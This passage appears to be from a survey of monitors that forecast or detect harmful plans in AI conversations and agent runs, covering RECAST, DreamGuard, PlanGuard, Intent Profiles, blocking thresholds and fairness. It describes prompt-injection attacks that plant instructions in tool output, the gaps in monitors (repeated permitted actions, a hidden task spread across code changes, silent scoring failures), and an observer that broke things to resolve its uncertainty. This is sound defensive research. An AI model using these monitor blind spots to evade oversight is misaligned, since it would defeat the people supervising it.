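A harm checker that can still block later steps needs to know how soon harm will occur. RECAST, a forecasting system by Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, estimates this directly. If dₜ is the number of turns from turn t until the conversation first becomes unsafe, RECAST estimates

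πₜ(h) = P(dₜ = h | the first t turns)

for h = 1, 2 and 3, along with the probability that nothing unsafe happens within three turns. Its warning score is the sum πₜ(1) + πₜ(2) + πₜ(3), and it raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold.

RECAST checks conversations for signs of coming harm without ever stating what the user wants. It turns each request and reply into a list of 1,024 numbers and compares the newest exchange with both the recent ones and a summary of the older ones. A neural network then tracks how this combination changes from turn to turn. The network learned from 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations which changes tend to precede harm.

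The system warned of 88.3 per cent of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3 per cent of harmless conversations. Both rates varied widely by subject. For privacy violations, it warned of 94.3 per cent of failures but had a false-alarm rate of 24.6 per cent. For chemical and biological harm, it warned of 77.1 per cent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent. False alarms were also more common in long conversations, occurring in 19.3 per cent of those with eight or more turns and 5.3 per cent of those with three or fewer.

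Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 raised the share of failures with a warning from 85.7 to 91.8 per cent, and false alarms from 9.8 to 18.6 per cent. The average lead grew from 2.07 to 3.32 turns, which is not necessarily an improvement. The score is supposed to measure the risk over the next three turns, so an average above three means that at least some warnings at the lowest threshold came before the failure was within that range.

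The warning score adds the three probabilities together, so it discards information a checker could use about when harm is likely. Suppose RECAST gives a 5 per cent chance of harm in the next turn, 15 per cent in two turns and 40 per cent in three. The score is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm. But a checker that can still intervene next turn runs only a 5 per cent risk by waiting, and that turn may provide evidence that clears the user.

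RECAST was less effective at preventing attacks than at warning of them. When Lin, Qian and colleagues used it to defend three chat models against four attack methods, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 71.5 to 45.9 per cent. If it had prevented 88.3 per cent of the successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 8 per cent. Two of the attack methods were absent from the training data, which may explain part of the gap. With THRD, a defence that uses the conversation history without forecasting, the success rate was about the same (45.7 per cent).

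DreamGuard, by Lin, Yu and colleagues, applies forecasting to an agent's actions. It uses a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes after an action. The monitor keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it at every step, so it doesn't have to reread the trace. When the agent proposes an action, DreamGuard predicts the summary that would follow. It then uses that prediction to calculate the risk that the action itself is hazardous and the risk that the run is heading for a hazard. It blocks the action if the first risk is high enough, and holds it if the combined evidence from recent steps is strong enough.

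To learn the second risk, the network needs a target for each step before a hazard. For a step that comes n steps before the first hazardous action, within a fixed range, the target is

e^{−(n−1)/ρ},

where ρ controls how quickly the target falls with distance. With ρ = 2, the targets are 1 for the step just before the hazard, 0.61 for the one before that and 0.37 for the one before that. Every step of a safe run has a target of 0.

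In the office, opening the outside folder (S) comes just before the harmful copy, so its target is 1 in a theft and 0 in a migration. If 2 of every 100 runs that reach S are thefts, a network given only the actions minimises its error by predicting 0.02 at S in every run. Like goal recognition, forecasting can't distinguish a theft from a migration when their histories are identical.

Lin, Yu and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs in which risk built up over several steps. In a test with live agents, it reached a safety rate of 72.9 per cent while preserving 90.4 per cent of task utility, the best balance among the systems they compared.

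The results for RECAST and DreamGuard can't be compared with the timing results from Oxford, because any warning before the harm counts as a success for RECAST and DreamGuard, however much preparation is still to come. The Oxford monitor that rates all the tasks so far also does well by that standard. With a threshold fixed in advance, its first flag came before or inside the window in 92.6 per cent of harmful traces, and it flagged 8.0 per cent of harmless ones. Its score falls to 3.8 per cent if only flags inside the window count.

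### Whether naming the goal helps

None of the main experiments with these systems isolates the effect of stating possible goals. To isolate it, researchers would have to train or prompt the same model twice, with the same data and a similar amount of reasoning, and have only one version state the goals.

Miah and colleagues compare TRACE before and after its second stage of training, but both versions weigh a benign reading against an adversarial one, so the comparison doesn't show whether weighing them helps. STAIR doesn't weigh the two readings, but it was also trained on different data, which included no conversations with attacks spread over several turns. TRACE's lead over STAIR could therefore come from the training data. Miah and colleagues also found that, on turns with an adversarial score of 5 or 6, the model moved from declining to answering as the benign score rose from 2 to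 8. Its decisions therefore agree with the readings it writes, but a model that never wrote them down might make the same decisions.

Lin, Qian and colleagues removed parts of RECAST one at a time. When they removed the older history, for example, the share of failures with a warning fell from 88.3 to 80.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 12.3 to 18.3 per cent. This is good evidence that older turns matter, but none of the versions named a goal.

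The nearest thing to a direct comparison is in the Oxford benchmark. One of its monitors lists up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, gives each a probability of harm and uses the largest as its score. Two others receive the same messages and give a single probability that the user's goal is harmful, one of them immediately and the other after reasoning step by step. On split-up tasks they performed as follows:

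| Language model | Monitor | AUC | Harmful traces caught | First flag in the window, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Immediate answer | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemma | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |
| Gemma | List of hypotheses | 0.960 | 92.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | Immediate answer | 0.966 | 96.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.962 | 96.1% | 21.0% |
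| Qwen3.6 | List of hypotheses | 0.965 | 95.8% | 22.8% |

Listing hypotheses brought no consistent gain. On Gemma, it improved the timing of the flags compared with an immediate answer, but free step-by-step reasoning improved it more, so the benefit may come from reasoning at greater length. On Qwen3.6, the three monitors were almost equal, and listing hypotheses took about 52,600 output tokens per trace, more than any of the monitors that reasoned step by step.

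This is weak evidence against plan recognition, because the monitor names goals without working out the remaining steps and uses the largest probability of harm instead of weighing all its hypotheses together. But the evidence fits the earlier argument that a checker can estimate harm without naming a plan. Written hypotheses could still help a person investigating a case if they reflect how the model reached its decision. That was doubtful for the explanations in the goal-recognition tests.

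### Monitoring live agents

A false-positive rate of 10 per cent is high for everyday use. Pramod and colleagues chose it because it was the loosest common limit that most of their monitors could meet. They tested three basic monitors on both kinds of misuse with Gemma. At a limit of 2 per cent, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold because too many harmless traces received the highest score. They warn against treating good AUC figures as evidence that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

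Reading the full history also takes more computation as a run grows. In a run of 50 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes the equivalent of 1,275 messages, about 25 times as much text as one that reads each message once. The forecasting systems avoid most of this extra computation. RECAST adds about 48 milliseconds per turn, and DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call. TRACE writes an average of 251 tokens of assessment per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 in conversations with an attacker.

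A monitor can also fail without any visible error. When Pramod and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its default settings, it used up its output limit on reasoning and never gave a score. Their software recorded the lowest score each time, and the AUC of one monitor fell from 0.967 to 0.500. They noticed that the number of different scores had dropped from 303 to 10. A company can check for such a drop without knowing which traces are harmful.

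Finally, a harmful task may be spread over the traces of several agents. A monitor that watches each agent separately then has the same limitation as a per-action check, because it never sees the steps together. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that hands out the work, since its trace contains every request. That works only if the company controls that agent and it hands out all the work. Longer histories may not be enough to catch a hidden task either. Pramod and colleagues report that Hills, Caspary and Stickland studied an agent that spread one over several separate code changes. Monitors that only saw more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

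## Acting on an uncertain estimate of the plan

A harm checker usually has to decide whether to allow an action while the probability of a harmful plan is still far from 0 or 1. The right decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability. If the possible harm is severe enough, the checker should stop even an action that is almost certainly harmless.

### The blocking threshold

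Let p be the probability that the agent is following a harmful plan, c the cost of stopping a harmless plan, and L the loss from letting a harmful one through. Allowing the action has an expected loss of pL, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)c. Blocking is better when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L).

Ray's condition for a gate gives the same threshold if a block leaves the expected future cost unchanged.

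If L is 1,000 times c, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If 1 in 1,000 of the office agent's runs is a theft, the probability of theft is 0.33 per cent once the agent has opened the outside folder (S). That is above the threshold, so the checker should stop the run, although 299 of every 300 runs it stops are harmless. Allowing 300 such runs loses 1,000c through the one theft, while stopping them all loses 299c.

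The checker should still wait until the agent proposes the copy (C), because the probability is the same there and stopping the run earlier prevents no more harm. A checker that controls only the database has to decide at the export (E), where the probability is 0.1 per cent. The two losses are then almost equal, at 1,000 and 999 units for every 1,000 runs.

The company doesn't need an exact figure for L, because the decision at C depends only on whether a theft is more or less than 299 times as bad as a blocked migration. With the ratio of 100 used earlier, the checker should allow the copy. L should include only the loss that a block prevents. If half of all blocked thieves get the data out by another route, L falls from 1,000 to 500 and blocking is still right, but it stops being right if more than about 70 per cent do.

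A probability this small is hard to verify. Among 3,000 runs that a recogniser rates at 0.33 per cent, a company should find about ten thefts if the rating is right and three if the true figure is 0.1 per cent. Few companies will have that many similar runs, and some thefts will go undiscovered.

### How rarity affects alarms

RECAST, the forecasting system by Lin, Qian and colleagues, warned of 88.3 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 12.3 per cent of harmless conversations. Both rates are per conversation. A harmful conversation counts as detected if the first warning comes before the first failure, and a harmless one counts as a false alarm if it triggers any warning. If 12.3 per cent were instead the false-alarm rate for each turn, and turns were independent, about 65 per cent of harmless eight-turn conversations would trigger at least one alarm.

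Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Of a million conversations, 100 are then harmful, and RECAST flags about 88 of them. It also flags about 123,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,400, or 0.07 per cent, is correct. That is seven times the base rate, but still too low to justify a block even if L is 1,000 times c.

A stricter alarm setting barely helps. At the strictest setting Lin, Qian and colleagues report, RECAST warned of 85.7 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 9.8 per cent of harmless conversations. At that setting, about 1 alarm in 1,140 would be true. For half the alarms to be true at the original detection rate, false alarms would have to fall to about 1 in 11,300 harmless conversations.

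Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms than the test did, because Lin, Qian and colleagues built harmless conversations that share topics and vocabulary with harmful ones. But the labels are too unreliable to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 11,300. People who checked a sample of 1,000 responses agreed with the original labels on just over 86 per cent of them.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

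A checker can also ask about the agent's purpose, hold the dangerous step, narrow what the agent may do, or refer the case to a person. Some of these responses change the probability of theft, and others change the losses.

The table below compares them for 300 office runs that reach C, one of which is a theft, with c = 1 and L = 1,000. The rates are invented. When the company asks which supplier the folder belongs to, 95 per cent of migrators and 5 per cent of thieves give an answer the company can confirm. A human reviewer wrongly stops 1 per cent of migrations and misses 10 per cent of thefts. Stealing a narrowed copy would do a tenth of the harm.

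| Response at C | Loss from stopped migrations | Expected loss from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every copy | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block every copy | 299 | 0 | 299 |
| Ask for the supplier, and block if the answer fails | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Let a person decide | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| Allow only a narrowed copy | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The totals leave out the burden of asking, reviewing or working with part of a table. Asking lowers the total by 234 units over 300 runs compared with blocking every copy, so it is worthwhile if each question adds less than 0.78 units. An answer that the company can confirm lowers the probability of theft from 0.33 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, and an answer that it can't confirm raises it to 6 per cent.

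Holding only the irreversible step lets E and S go ahead and gives the company time to gather evidence. A hold can also produce evidence if the agent is allowed to continue with steps that don't depend on the copy. If the company queues the copy and the agent then deletes the export record, the probability of theft rises to 5.7 per cent while the data are still inside the company. A thief who knows about the queue can avoid this by not deleting the record.

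Narrowing the agent's permissions lowers L and leaves p unchanged. If the agent may copy only the fields that a supplier needs to begin work, L falls to 100 and the threshold rises to 0.99 per cent, so the copy can go ahead. If the agent then requests the remaining fields, the request may reveal little about its plan, since an honest migrator will also need them eventually.

A human reviewer can use evidence from outside the action sequence, for instance by phoning the supplier. The main constraint is time. At five minutes a case, the office would spend 25 hours on reviews for each theft among the runs. With one true alarm in 1,400, a team reviewing RECAST's alarms at the same pace would spend about 116 hours to find each true alarm.

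A reviewer's approval may also be too weak a reason to allow a run. With the rates above, approval lowers a probability of 0.33 per cent to 0.03 per cent, which is below the threshold. But if the run has already failed the supplier check, approval lowers the probability only from 6 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the check. The company should keep that copy blocked until it has better evidence.

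### Acting to learn more

Asking a question is a simple form of active goal recognition, in which the observer acts to learn what the agent is trying to do. *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) gives the example of police looking for a terrorist who is about to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police can block only one route, but they have a drone. They send it to the library, which is on the way to the airport but not to either station, because a sighting at a place on all three routes would not rule out any destination. If the drone spots the terrorist at the library, the airport is the only goal left.

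Shvo and McIlraith compared active and passive observers in seven domains, with 15 problems in each. The passive observer received only the observations in the original problem, while the active one could also carry out its own tests. They measured convergence, this time as the share of the original observations still to come when the observer settled on a goal. The active observer settled earlier in every domain, by 5.5 to 21.8 percentage points. In the computer-intrusion domain, where it could inspect server logs, it settled with 79.4 per cent of the observations still to come, compared with 66.3 per cent for the passive observer. The average problem had 11.5 observations, so the active observer needed about 2.4 of them and the passive one about 3.9.

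The evaluation favoured the active observer because it didn't count the time the observer's tests take. An observer that spends ten minutes reading logs may identify an intruder after the damage is done. The delay matters less for a harm checker that can hold the harmful step. The agents in the evaluation also followed optimal plans every time, and the observations contained no errors.

An observer that acts only to become certain may cause damage itself. When Shvo and McIlraith let the observer take any available action, its planner selected actions that made candidate goals impossible where it could, because the observer could then rule those goals out. The available actions included shutting down servers, changing locks and breaking vehicles. To prevent this, Shvo and McIlraith removed every observer action that could create or destroy a landmark of any candidate goal. A harm checker may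 be right to make theft impossible, but it needs a similar restriction to protect the migration.

The observer may also have other work to do. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) simulate the trade-off between working and watching the target. In one simulation, the target walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits for the observer to open it. At each step, the observer can work, which earns 10 points, look at the target, which loses 2, or open a door. Opening the right door once the target is there earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100. In a second simulation, the observer shares a room with the target and has to be in the right place to see it.

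| Observer | Average score, corridor | Average score, room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the target, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Works and ignores the target | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Helps the target and does no other work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The observer that chose when to look did nearly as well as the one with free information. In the corridor, it did its own work for the first few steps, when a look was unlikely to reveal the goal, and then checked at intervals. The delay did little harm because the target waited at its door. A thief won't wait voluntarily, but a checker can make it wait by holding C. The checker can then let E and S pass without questions and investigate only when the agent proposes the copy. The simulations were small, and the solver that Amato and Baisero used failed on versions with more than about 6,000 states.

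*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* uses a single motion detector to explain which observations are useful. If the detector is on a cell that leads to both goals, the agent will probably trigger it and reveal nothing about which goal it has. If the detector is on a cell that leads to only one goal, it is informative even when it isn't triggered, because the lack of a signal is evidence against that goal. In the office, searching for the supplier's contract is also useful whether or not the contract is found. The paper assumes that the agent doesn't know about the observer, but a thief who expects the search can prepare for it.

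### Checking against a declared plan

A checker needs much less inference if somebody declares the plan in advance. It can then compare each proposed action with the declaration, and it doesn't need a list of harmful plans or an estimate of how common theft is.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) applies this idea to prompt injection. A separate language model, the planner, receives only the user's instruction and the available tools. It lists the actions the task should need, including their parameters, such as a file name or a recipient. Because the planner never receives the tools' output, an attacker who plants instructions there can't influence the list.

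PlanGuard then checks every action the agent proposes. It allows an action that exactly matches one on the list and blocks any call to a tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but the parameters differ, PlanGuard suspends the action while another language model judges whether the difference is harmless. For example, a date written as "lastweek" instead of "last_week" should pass.

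Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a set of simulated injection attacks. To make the agent easy to hijack, they told it to obey any command in a tool's output. Attacks succeeded in 72.8 per cent of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it. PlanGuard blocked 1.49 per cent of harmless cases. Without the model that judges differences in parameters, it would have blocked 27 per cent of them in one half of the test and 38 per cent in the other. If PlanGuard's rates held in a setting where 1 case in 10,000 was an attack, about 1 in 150 blocks would stop an attack.

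Gong and Deng call the perfect score structural, because an attacker who can't influence the list can't add a tool to it. An attack that uses a permitted tool is harder to catch. Their example is the instruction "Pay the bill in the email", from which the planner can work out that the agent should make a payment, but not how much or to whom. In the office, a user might ask the agent to copy the customer table to the folder named in the supplier's email. If an attacker has changed the folder name in that email, C still looks like the declared step.

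PlanGuard also compares each action with a set, not a sequence. An agent with permission to make one copy can make more, because every repetition matches the same entry in the set. A company that cares about totals or order would have to add a check on the history of actions.

PlanGuard's protection depends on the user being honest. When an attacker hijacks the agent, the user's instruction is good evidence of what the agent should be doing, and any departure from it is suspicious. But if the user is the thief, they may tell the agent to move the customer records to a new supplier. The planner then lists E, S and C, and the agent carries them out as declared. In that case, the declaration helps only if the company checks it against something the user doesn't control, such as a register of contracts.

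In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compare requests with an Intent Profile instead of relying on the user's statement. The profile is a structured description of what the agent is for. A language model writes it from company policy, the agent's assigned role and its technical configuration, and company policy takes priority if they conflict. The profile lists the agent's permitted tasks, tools and data, and anything the agent must not do.

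In a test, a classifier sorted 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, deliberate attempts to misuse the agent, and attacks. Its score was F1, which is high only when a classifier finds most cases of a class and rarely applies that label wrongly. The average F1 over the four classes was 45 per cent when the classifier received the original policies and configuration, and 79 per cent when it received the profile. For innocent requests outside the agent's purpose, F1 rose from 8 to 76 per cent. The profile contained no information that wasn't in the original documents, so the gain came from how the information was organised.

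The evidence from completed runs is more mixed. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, the profile-based monitor had an AUC of 0.949, and AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, had 0.909. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the profile-based monitor caught slightly more of the successful attacks (93.3 against 91.2 per cent), but 75.9 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 95.9 per cent of AlignmentCheck's. In AgentDojo, users are always honest, so their requests are a reliable standard for judging the agent's behaviour.

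Only 97 of those runs contained no attack. Most of the runs that counted as harmless were attacks that had failed, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary work. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 97 runs could have a true false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent.

A system can also use a profile to narrow permissions. Copty and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests to fit the profile, for example by restricting the tools or data involved, or block them if it could not. They then simulated the agent's responses. Averaged over the four classes, the agent responded correctly to 85 per cent of requests, compared with 69 per cent without protection and 78 per cent with an existing filter. But it fully completed 91 per cent of legitimate requests, down from 97 per cent.

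An Intent Profile would stop a thief who asked a travel-booking agent to export the customer table. It would help much less in the sales office, where the agent's job includes migrations and a theft can look like one. The profile could permit copies only to suppliers under contract, but the protection would then come from the register of those suppliers, which a shield could also use.

### The privacy cost of longer histories

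A composition-aware check has to keep some record of earlier actions, whereas a per-action check can discard each action after checking it. A full trace may contain private messages, customer data and abandoned drafts, and anyone who breaks into the store gets all of it. The company may also be tempted to use the records for another purpose, such as judging how hard its employees work.

A checker often needs much less than the full trace, such as a running total or the summary that La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. RECAST works from lists of numbers instead of the text, though these may still reveal something about the text. But if only a summary is kept, a person under suspicion may be unable to explain an innocent action because its context is gone. One compromise is to keep a short summary of every run, and a full record of a suspicious run only while somebody is investigating it.

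Keeping less history can also increase false suspicion. Without the older turns, RECAST wrongly flagged 60 more of every 1,000 harmless conversations. A company that deletes histories to protect its users' privacy may therefore wrongly stop more of those users.

### Stopping people for what they might do

The threshold rule can require a checker to stop 299 honest people to stop one thief. A defender of the rule can reply that a block is a precaution rather than a punishment, and that the honest users might accept a short delay to protect their customers' data. This defence works best when the burden is small and everyone shares it. It is much weaker if a stopped run leads to a suspended account or a note in an employee's file, because the probability that the employee is guilty is still only 0.33 per cent.

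The company that sets c may also leave out losses to other people. If it counts its own lost time as 1 unit and the stopped person's lost time and embarrassment as another 3, c is 4 and the threshold rises to 0.4 per cent, so the checker should allow the copy. Some critics would reject this calculation altogether because they think a large enough benefit to others doesn't make it fair to treat an innocent person as a suspect. A company that accepts the objection could limit how often the checker may stop honest users, even if the limit raises the total expected loss.

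Priors raise a further problem because they come from other people's behaviour. Suppose that 0.4 per cent of contractors' copies to outside folders are thefts, compared with 0.05 per cent of employees' copies. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the checker stops every contractor's copy and no employee's, although 249 of every 250 contractors' copies are honest. Separate priors reduce the total loss, but they cause the checker to stop honest contractors because of other contractors' thefts. They can also reinforce themselves. If the company investigates only contractors, it will discover only contractors' thefts, and its records will seem to confirm the difference.

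A monitor can raise false alarms more often for some users than others even when it has no information about who they are. RECAST's false-alarm rate was 24.6 per cent for conversations related to privacy violations and 2.4 per cent for those related to misinformation and hate. Someone with an honest question about protecting personal data might therefore be about ten times as likely to be wrongly stopped as someone with an honest question about misinformation or hate. The higher false-alarm rate in long conversations also puts people with long, complicated tasks at a disadvantage.

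A company can reduce the unfairness by choosing a response that fits the evidence. When the estimate is 0.33 per cent, it can hold the copy and ask every user the same question about the supplier, without accusing anyone. It can tell the user why the copy is waiting, let a person correct a mistake, and delete the suspicion from its records once it has verified the supplier. A rule that holds every copy to an unregistered folder is fairer in one respect, because it depends on the folder rather than on a prediction about the person, but it delays more honest work.
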